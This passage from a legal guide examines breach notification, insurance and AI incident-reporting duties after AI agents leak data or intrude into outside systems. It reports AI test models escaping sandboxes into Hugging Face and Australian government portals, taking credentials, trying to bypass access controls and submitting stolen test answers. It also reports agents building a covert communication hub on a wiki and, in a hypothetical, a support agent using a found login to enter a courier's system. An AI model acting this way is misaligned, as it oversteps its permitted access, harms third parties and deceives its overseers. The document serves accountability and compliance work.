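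The insurer will want the same agent logs and access records as the regulator, and the policy requires the retailer to cooperate with the insurer's investigation. The retailer should also avoid signing away claims against the contractor or its software suppliers. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually pursue whoever else was responsible, and Beazley's policy forbids the insured to damage that right after an incident. If the agent has made the same error in 14 other tickets, the retailer should report them together, because Beazley treats related and repeated events as a single loss with one discovery date.

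### Answering application questions about agents

An insurer may refuse a claim, or cancel the policy as if it had never existed, if the company gave wrong answers when it applied. PLF's form expressly relies on the policyholder's statements to the insurer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a second login check, to protect its servers. The company agreed to cancel the policy from the beginning.

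An equivalent mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose an application form asks whether a person approves every transfer of customer data to outsiders. The retailer's finance manager might answer yes because staff need approval for such transfers, even though the agent's log for Friday contains the entry "Human approval: not required". Whoever completes the form should check the agent's settings with the engineers who run it.

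"We do not use AI agents" is another risky answer, since employees may have connected their own assistants to company accounts. A more accurate answer would list the agents the retailer knows about, the data they can reach and the actions they can take on their own, and explain how the retailer looks for other agents. If the form doesn't ask about agents, the retailer should ask its broker what it must still disclose, because the duty to disclose varies between countries. It should keep a copy of its answers and the evidence behind them.

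### What the retailer might recover

Suppose the retailer's database kept no access records, so it writes to all 3,000 customers. Nobody finds evidence that an outsider used the key, which means that the claim depends on the agent's disclosure. All of the following amounts are assumptions:

| Cost | Amount | Would a typical cyber policy cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irish legal advice | €12,000 | Yes |
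| Forensic investigation | €30,000 | Yes, with consent |
| Notices and call centre, at €4 per customer | €12,000 | Yes |
| Californian legal advice | €6,000 | Yes, if the policy covers American law |
| Defending and settling customers' claims | €25,000 | Yes, with consent |
| Regulatory fine | €20,000 | Assume not |
| Staff time | €8,000 | No |
| Repairing the export tool | €7,000 | No |
| **Total** | **€120,000** | |

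The potentially insured costs come to €85,000. With a retention of €10,000 and sufficiently high limits, the insurer would pay at most €75,000. The wording produces these results:

| Wording and outcome | Insurer pays | Retailer bears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative: the policy expressly covers disclosure by the company's AI agent | €75,000 | €45,000 |
| Silent: the insurer accepts that the disclosure was unauthorised | €75,000 | €45,000 |
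| Silent: the insurer settles for 60%, after a dispute that costs the retailer €15,000 | €45,000 | €90,000 |
| Silent: the insurer refuses and the retailer gives up | €0 | €120,000 |
| Exclusion: the policy excludes any loss arising out of AI | €0 | €120,000 |

A silent policy can therefore pay as much as an affirmative one, but the retailer will not know whether it is covered until it claims. If the insurer refuses to pay, a loss of this size may not justify a lawsuit.

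Ordinary terms can reduce the payment even under the affirmative wording. If the retailer hired the investigators without the insurer's consent and the insurer refused to pay their bill, the payment would fall from €75,000 to €45,000. The kendo association's policy also excludes claims and expenses under American law. With that exclusion, the retailer would lose cover for the Californian legal advice and probably for the €2,400 cost of contacting the 600 Californians, so the insurer would pay €66,600.

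## When an agent breaks into another organisation's systems

Suppose the Irish retailer's agent had made a different mistake. A customer asks about a missing parcel, and the courier's public tracking page doesn't show where it is. The agent finds a courier employee's login in an old support ticket, uses it to enter the courier's internal system and copies the delivery records of 400 people, all customers of other shops, into its memory. The retailer's engineer discovers this in the agent log the next morning, but the courier has not noticed.

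The courier is now the data holder, and the retailer is the operator of the agent that broke in. The courier has to assess the breach, but only the retailer knows it happened.

### Why the operator may have no duty to tell the victim

Breach laws place duties on whoever was looking after the data. Under the GDPR, the retailer was neither controller nor processor of the 400 records when its agent entered the courier's system. NIS2 covers incidents that affect the reporting organisation's own services, and American state laws cover businesses that own, license or maintain the data. HSF Kramer concludes that the victim remains the regulated party, whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent.

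Not requiring intruders to tell the victim makes sense for ordinary intruders, because nobody expects them to report themselves. It makes less sense when the intruder is a company's AI agent, because a company with a legal department would probably comply with such a duty.

The gap is at least as wide in the United States, where no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. They add that most of the reported intrusions by AI agents did not expose personal data. In those cases, even the victim may have nothing to report under data protection law. Some AI developers must report serious incidents to an authority, but the report does not necessarily reach the victim.

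### When another duty could arise

The retailer's position changes if it holds personal data. The 400 records are in its agent's memory, and the model provider may have received them too. The retailer could argue that it is not the controller of this copy because it never decided to collect the data. That argument is much weaker once the engineer has found the records and the retailer has to choose whether to keep them.

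As a controller, the retailer would need a lawful basis for holding the records. Article 14 of the GDPR would also normally require it to tell the 400 people within a month that it has their data, unless an exception applies, such as disproportionate effort. Neither rule expressly requires the retailer to tell the courier, but the courier would almost certainly find out if the retailer wrote to its recipients. If the agent had also passed the records to another company, the retailer might have to report a personal data breach of its own.

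A victim would have a weak argument that California's duty to notify the owner of the data covers an operator with a copy in its logs. That duty seems to be meant for service providers, and the victim was maintaining the data when the agent took it.

A contract is more likely to create a duty to report. If the retailer connects to the courier's systems under an agreement, that agreement may require it to report misuse of a login or any unauthorised access. HSF Kramer advises operators to check the terms of every platform their agents use. Contracts help least when an agent enters the system of an unrelated organisation, because the two organisations may not have one.

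That leaves negligence, the general duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. English law does not usually hold people liable for failing to warn someone of a danger, but it can if they created the danger. Suppose the retailer says nothing for three weeks, and in the second week a criminal uses the same login to steal the courier's whole database. The courier could argue that a phone call would have prevented the theft. But courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which may be the only loss if the intrusion breaks no equipment.

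Negligence also sets no deadline. It gives the victim a possible claim afterwards, whereas the victim most needs the information on the first day.

### Hugging Face: the victim disclosed first

In the first well-known case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when the models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing who the intruder was.

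| Date (2026) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and responds |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it publicly, without knowing who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own and shares preliminary findings |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents also used accounts on four other services |
| 29 July | OpenAI says that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research will assess the models' behaviour |

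According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking at the time whether customer or partner data were affected, and it promised to contact any affected parties directly. It also hired outside investigators, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

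The five days between the two announcements do not show how long OpenAI knew. HSF Kramer wrote that OpenAI became aware only after Hugging Face's disclosure, but OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff saw strange activity on their own network before they connected it with Hugging Face. Neither account gives the date they first saw it, which would matter most if an operator had a duty to tell its victims.

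The police report also left OpenAI in an awkward position. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". An operator that comes forward before the victim goes to the police can at least explain what happened first.

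Other organisations besides Hugging Face needed to be told. Lowenstein's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that an agent had first used part of a service that a customer ran on the infrastructure of Modal Labs, a cloud company. In such a case the operator should contact both the cloud company and its customer, since either might assume the other already knows. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the owners of other affected services directly.

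### Anthropic: notice three days after discovery

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. It searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total. The tests had used an environment from Irregular, the outside firm in Meta's case, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the models with internet access.

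According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It identified all three incidents on Friday, notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday, and published its account on Thursday 30 July. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

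Notice came soon after discovery, though even a weekend is a long time for a company that doesn't know an agent has copied its credentials. The intrusions took much longer to discover, as the earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. Prompt notice also does not always mean that the victim finds out promptly, since Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published.

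It can also be hard to say who the victims are. One of the incidents briefly affected 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company whose infrastructure the model then entered. Anthropic counted that company among the three. It also notified the operators of the public service through which the incident spread, but its post does not mention any notice to the owners of the other 14 systems.

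Disclosing a breach to the public is separate from notifying the victim. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google didn't disclose this publicly for nearly two months, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The delay would matter much less to the three companies if Google had notified them on the first day.

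### Services Australia: an email to a public inbox

OpenAI also searched its earlier tests after the Hugging Face incident. In August it found that a model had entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, not to test its hacking ability, and the model could not find the figures in public sources.

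The timeline comes mainly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, about 04:00 to 05:00 | The model enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
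| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep, about 36 hours later |
| 14 September | After the weekend, the agency's security team starts to check whether the reported weakness is real |
| 15 September | The team confirms it |
| Nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator are among those who learn of the incident |
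| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it wrote to the agency. It explained that it had wanted to give the affected agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and said it should also have handled its response better. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company accepted it should have told the government when it first learned of the suspected breaches.

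A wrong first report can cause alarm and send the victim's staff looking in the wrong place, so wanting a complete account is understandable. But the extra month did not produce a correct one. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or credentials. Its later statement, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. Anyone who relied on the email could have decided that there were no passwords or keys to replace.

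OpenAI maintained that the model had not accessed individual patient records. If that is right, the data were mostly aggregate statistics and internal files, and a data breach law would probably not have required notice to patients. The agency still needed to know about the intrusion and the files written to its server.

OpenAI understandably sent its email to the kind of address that many organisations publish for people who discover security flaws. But such inboxes are for reports of weaknesses that somebody might exploit, and OpenAI's own model had already exploited this one. The email described a "security vulnerability", and the staff who found it began by checking whether the vulnerability existed. It would have been harder to treat the email as an ordinary tip if OpenAI had written, "Our model entered your server on 19 June".

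Services Australia added delays of its own. Under the GDPR, a victim that took as long as Services Australia did to open an email containing clear evidence of a personal data breach would have used about half of its 72 hours, if the authority counted from the email's arrival. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents of this kind, and that officials did not consider the incident's wider implications early because they were unsure how new it was.

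At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced immediate notice and regular updates for affected parties, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". The company's conduct in July supports that claim, except in the case of the organisation it had not yet reached.

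### The event that OpenAI did not at first disclose

OpenAI's review identified activity at four Australian agencies. According to Human Resources Director's *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (2026), OpenAI notified Services Australia and the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September. It notified the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare only on 24 September, after the story was public.

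OpenAI said the activity at the institute had not met its disclosure threshold because it "seemed consistent with public access". The agents had downloaded statistics that appeared to be publicly available and had not compromised any system. On those facts, there was no breach to report under any of the data protection laws discussed here.

However, Gibson's article also includes OpenAI's statement that the agents had tried to bypass the institute's access controls and failed. According to Information Age, the agent that entered the Medicare portal had first tried to get non-public data from the institute. A security team would want to know about these attempts, if only to check that they had failed.

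A duty to report every failed attempt would be useless, because automated programs probe public websites constantly and security teams could not read all the notices. An operator could instead report only when its agent tried to get round a control. If the agent only read public pages, the operator can record the event without reporting it. If the agent tried to get into a restricted area of an identifiable organisation's systems, even unsuccessfully, the operator could send that organisation a short message, which takes little effort.

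### Criminal exposure as a reason to wait

Another operator might hesitate to notify the affected organisation because the notice could sound like a confession. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if that access is unauthorised and the person knows it is. HSF Kramer says that no court has tested how knowledge and intent apply to the operator of an autonomous agent.

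The retailer seems fairly safe from prosecution. Its staff wanted the agent to find a parcel, and none of them intended it to enter the courier's system or knew that it would. A company that tests a model's hacking skills is closer to the offence, because its staff do want the model to break into a computer, and under the Act the intent need not concern any particular computer. But they intend the model to access a test system whose owner has agreed to it. If the model then enters a third party's system, a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone at the company knowingly intended unauthorised access.

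Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or are likely to do so. Recklessness about the impairment can be enough. Doing an act includes "causing an act to be done", which could cover using an agent, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. HSF Kramer doubts that the section applies when no human knew the agent was acting against someone else's system.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act raises a similar problem because it requires intentional access without authorisation or beyond it. The companies that ran the agents in these cases are known, so Fischer and Presta go too far in inferring that no clear responsible party can be identified when AI systems act by themselves. A prosecutor may be unable to find a person with the necessary intent, but a victim suing for negligence would not have to prove intent.

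The uncertainty is a good reason to have a lawyer read the first message, but not to delay it for weeks. Section 1 depends on what people knew and intended when the computer was accessed, so a notice sent afterwards cannot create an intent that nobody had. A careless notice could contain damaging evidence, such as a guess that engineers "must have known" the agent had internet access, but a lawyer can remove a guess in an hour.

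Waiting also creates risks that the original accident did not. Once the retailer's engineer has read the log, the retailer knows what its agent can do. If the retailer then leaves the agent running with the same login, it will find it much harder to argue that it did not foresee the next intrusion.

Keeping the copied records is risky too. Section 170 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the controller's consent, or to retain them afterwards without it. A British operator that obtained the records by accident could come closer to an offence by knowingly keeping them without telling the controller. The Act has defences, including where keeping the data is necessary to prevent or detect crime. The simplest protection is to tell the controller and ask what it wants done with the copy. Quietly deleting everything, including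 the log, would be worse, since the log may be the operator's best evidence that nobody told the agent to break in.

The law may also come to depend less on intent. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the Australian review recommended options for a "failure to prevent" offence. An operator facing such an offence would gain little from arguing that it did not intend the intrusion, and a record of prompt warnings might help it more.

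### How to tell the victim

The retailer should first stop the agent and preserve its records, then telephone the courier's head of security or whoever is on duty for security incidents. It should also send that person a written message and ask them to confirm receipt. It can write to a public inbox as well, but shouldn't rely on that alone. If nobody answers, the retailer can try the company that hosts the courier's systems or the national incident response team.

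The courier also needs a way to check that the call is genuine. A stranger who claims that an AI agent has broken in and asks for an urgent reply sounds much like a scammer. The retailer should invite the courier to call back on a number listed on the retailer's website, and should not ask for passwords.

The first message can be short, and it should go out the same day:

| Item | What the retailer could write to the courier |
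| --- | --- |
| What happened | Our customer support agent entered your delivery system on Tuesday between 14:10 and 14:16, Irish time. You had not authorised this |
| What it used | The login of one of your employees, whose username we will give you by telephone. Please disable it now |
| What it took or changed | It copied about 400 delivery records. We have found no changes to your system so far, but we are still checking |
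| What we still hold | One copy, which we have isolated. Our model provider may hold another. We have deleted nothing |
| What we do not know | Whether the agent entered your system on earlier days |
| Next step | The name and mobile number of our engineer, and an update by 17:00 today |

"We have found no changes so far" is safer than "there were no changes", as the correction about the Australian credentials shows. Like the notice to the regulator, the message doesn't explain why the agent broke in. It also leaves out who should pay, so that the retailer doesn't admit liability without its insurer's consent.

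The call will probably start the courier's own 72-hour notification period, so the courier will first want to know how many people are affected and what types of data are involved.

The courier next needs evidence it can compare with its own records, such as the network addresses the agent used, the time of each action and a list of the files it opened. Each time should include its time zone. Pearlman dates the Medicare intrusion to 18 June and Information Age dates it to 19 June, presumably because one used American time. An agency that searched only the wrong day's records might conclude that nothing had happened.

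Even a capable victim needs this help. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and could reconstruct what they had done, but still did not know which model was behind them. Because the logs show how to get into the courier's systems, the retailer should send them through a secure channel, after removing anything that belongs to other victims. HSF Kramer points out that identifying the operator may help a victim recover its losses. That may make the retailer's lawyers reluctant to share the logs, but if the courier sues, a court can probably order the retailer to hand them over anyway.

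The retailer should then agree with the courier on what happens to the copied records. The courier may want the retailer to keep them until the courier has checked which people are affected, then delete them and confirm the deletion in writing. The agreement has to cover the agent's memory, its logs, any backups and whatever the retailer's suppliers hold. If the intrusion happened while a company was training a model, as may have happened in the Medicare case, the company should also say whether it used any of the copied material for training.

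The two organisations can agree on publication more easily before either has drafted an announcement. The Australian documents show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. An early announcement can attract attackers to a weakness that the victim has not fixed. But the victim should not be able to postpone publication indefinitely, since other organisations may have the same weakness or the same agent may have accessed their systems. Anthropic's approach was a reasonable compromise. It published three days after sending its notices, and it protected the victims by leaving out their names and withholding most of the transcripts.

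The retailer and the courier could agree to publish on a fixed date or as soon as the courier fixes the vulnerability, whichever comes first. Neither should delay a legally required notice while they negotiate the wording.

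## Laws that make AI developers report incidents

Newer laws require mainly AI developers to tell a regulator when an AI system misbehaves, and usually for harms much larger than a leaked customer list. Neither the retailer nor the courier has to make such a report.

### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to "frontier developers", companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Few companies work on that scale. They must report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define in the same way. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has four categories:

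- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

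A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

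The laws differ more in their deadlines than in their definitions. The table draws on New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
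| Applies | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; duties on audits and safety frameworks follow in 2028 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
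| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the New York and Illinois penalties for failing to do so apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

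An ordinary data leak is not a critical safety incident, however many people it affects. If an agent published the medical records of five million patients, notices and lawsuits might cost more than $1 billion, but this probably would not count as damage to or loss of property. The laws do cover intangible property, so the theft of extremely valuable trade secrets might qualify. A fall in the victim's share price would not count in New York or Illinois, because both exclude lost equity value. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights, perhaps the most dangerous leak an AI company could suffer, is not reportable if nobody is hurt and no catastrophic harm follows.

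### Did the Hugging Face intrusion qualify?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the three laws to the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models. Only California's law was in force at the time, but because the laws share a definition, a similar incident in 2027 would raise the same question in all three states. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the intrusion could qualify only under the category for deception, and only if it met every part of that category.

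The models may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they got round its restrictions and then tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But a model that escapes through a software flaw can defeat a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and that public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

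The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The models got past OpenAI's controls by using a previously unknown flaw to leave the test environment. If they then presented stolen answers as their own work, they deceived OpenAI about their test results, but that deception did not help them escape. Evidence that they had disguised their network traffic or falsified a log would be much stronger evidence that they used deception to subvert controls or monitoring.

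The exception for tests is less of an obstacle. It concerns tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI designed this one to make its models escape or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena also think the exception arguably doesn't apply. OpenAI could respond that hacking was the behaviour it wanted to elicit, since it was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off some of their safety filters to do so.

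They consider "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest part to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential to do harm, and an intrusion that causes limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths.

The case for coverage is stronger on this point than they allow. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the intrusion seems to have involved both. The category also requires only increased risk. If the absence of mass harm ruled an incident out, the category would add almost nothing to the separate one for catastrophic harm that has already occurred. Models that can break out of one company and into another without being told to could do far more damage in the network of a hospital or an electricity company.

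The risk was arguably foreseeable too. Some months earlier, METR had reported that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. California's legislature named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among its reasons for passing SB 53, and said that reports should help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge.

None of this shows deception, so on the public facts it remains doubtful that the law covers the incident. OpenAI has the logs and can judge better than outsiders whether the models concealed anything. If they did, OpenAI had a strong reason to report. It had identified the agents as its own by 21 July, so California's deadline would have been no later than 5 August. Under the 72-hour rule that starts in January, the deadline would have been no later than 24 July.

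The public may never find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state's Attorney General is investigating the intrusion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

The state would not have learned much from a report either. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to name the organisation that its model broke into. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer may need a full investigation to know whether its model was deceptive, although the purpose of reporting is to reveal such information. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois helps a little, but the developer must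 still reasonably believe that the incident meets every part of the definition.

### Two separate duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, in Article 73, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models, in Article 55. Both concern a "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

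- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on the market. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

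Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but under the amended Article 113 it probably has nothing to apply to until the postponed high-risk rules take effect, in December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 55 already applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

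Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does, although it is voluntary and binds only the companies that sign it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has signed it in full. The time runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
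| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm can be enough to require a report, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for critical infrastructure. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), reports must include the chain of events, the harm, the affected parties, the model's involvement and the root cause. These details go well beyond what California requires, and they would answer many of the questions that the Hugging Face intrusion left open.

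The intrusion fits the Code's five-day category well because the agents took credentials and got into internal datasets. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 21 July, its first report was due by 26 July.

The Act itself is less clear, because its definition of a serious incident lists four outcomes and a cybersecurity breach is not one of them. A developer that had not signed the Code could argue that an intrusion was not a serious incident if it hurt nobody, caused no lasting disruption and did only minor damage to property. HSF Kramer similarly concluded in July that the answer would depend on consequences that were still under investigation. OpenAI would find this argument harder to make because it signed the Code, which lists such breaches.

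OpenAI might also argue that Article 2 of the Act applies, since it excludes testing of AI models before they are on the market and one of the two models in the intrusion was unreleased. This argument would be weaker for the other model if OpenAI had already released it. The American laws have no such gap, since they expressly require developers to state whether an incident involved internal use.

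Some misbehaviour fits none of the Code's categories. For example, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web points out that this involved no clear security breach or measurable harm, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under the Code, even though regulators would presumably want to know why it happened.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. The amendments that postponed the high-risk rules did not change this date. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Hugging Face intrusion happened a few weeks before enforcement began, so the Commission could not fine OpenAI immediately, but it might be able to fine a developer that still owed a report in August.

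The Commission is solely responsible for supervising general-purpose models. Under the July amendments on EUR-Lex, its AI Office generally also supervises agents that a company builds on its own model, while other companies that use those agents remain under national supervision. The retailer would therefore deal with an Irish authority even if the AI Office were investigating the company that made its agent.

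### When a data leak could infringe fundamental rights

One category in the EU definition of a serious incident, the infringement of obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, could cover a leak of personal data. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right under Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the GDPR exists partly to protect it. Read literally, the category includes cases where an AI system leads a company to break the GDPR's security rules. On that reading, a high-risk system that sent one applicant's file to the wrong employer might have caused a serious incident.

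The Commission's draft guidance would have providers report only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). If a recruitment agent published the health information of 200,000 job applicants, that would probably meet the threshold. The same mistake with 12 applicants would not, although the GDPR might require notice to all 12.

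The threshold makes sense because data protection authorities already receive reports of smaller leaks, but it is not settled law. The Commission published the guidance as a draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It does not appear to have issued a final version. The Act's definition also does not include the words "on a large scale", so a court could read the category more broadly.

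A large leak may still fall outside the definition, because a company can suffer a personal data breach without infringing any obligation. A provider may not know for months whether the security was adequate. It is sensible to report a large leak without waiting to find out, particularly since the Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

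The category of fundamental-rights infringements matters most for providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. For many of their high-risk systems, these infringements are the only kind of AI incident Article 73 requires them to report. A large data leak could therefore be one of the few incidents they have to report twice.

The rules for general-purpose models are even less clear, because the draft guidance does not address Article 55, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The same definition applies, so a model provider could reasonably use the same threshold. But one fault in a widely used model might cause small leaks at hundreds of companies, and the draft leaves open whether the provider should count them together. The provider probably should if the leaks share a cause, since no single operator could see the pattern.

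### Who has to report

An ordinary company that runs a support agent usually owes no AI-incident report, even if it leaks a lot of personal data. A frontier developer may owe one when no personal data leaked at all:

| Incident | AI-incident report |
| --- | --- |
| A shop's support agent posts a customer list in the wrong place | None |
| In 2028, a recruitment agent publishes 200,000 applicants' health information | Probably, from the agent's provider under Article 73 |
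| A developer's model breaks into another company and takes credentials, but no personal data | Under the Code, within five days if the breach is serious; doubtful under the state laws |
| A frontier model falsifies its activity log so that its developer will not notice it planning an attack on a power grid | Probably, from the developer under the state laws |

The Irish retailer is in the first row. It has not trained a frontier model, its support agent is not high-risk, and it does not provide a general-purpose model, so it does not have to report the incident to the AI authorities. It must still notify the Data Protection Commission of the breach.

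Lightly fine-tuning a frontier model on its old support tickets would probably not make the retailer a frontier developer. The American laws count the computing power used in the original training towards a model's total, but they define a frontier developer as a company that itself uses, or intends to use, enough to reach the threshold.

Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the retailer would have to report serious incidents if it used a high-risk agent, for instance to rank job applicants. Article 26 requires an operator that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

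The developer of the model behind the support agent probably does not have to report the customer list leak either. The agent did not deceive the developer, and a leak affecting 3,000 people is unlikely to be large enough to require a report under the Commission's draft. The retailer should tell the developer about the leak anyway, because the same fault may be affecting the developer's other customers. Developers that have signed the Code must give customers and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents.

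Telling the model provider would matter more if the agent had broken into the courier's system. The provider would then have to decide whether its model had been involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. If so, and if it had signed the Code, it would have five days to report from when it became aware of that involvement, which might be when the retailer called.

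## Reporting rules now being written for agents

Two incidents in 2026 fit none of the enacted laws well, although regulators would probably have wanted to hear about both. OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki with posts, and an Anthropic model applied for American visas. From what is publicly known, neither exposed anyone's personal data. Governments have since proposed rules that would cover such cases. Most of these rules concern AI developers, and none yet combines a legal duty to report with a fixed deadline.

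### The wiki and OpenAI's disclosure framework

Four outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed that the company's agents had turned part of the wiki into a hub for communicating with one another, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Reuters, which had exclusive access to the research, reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks.

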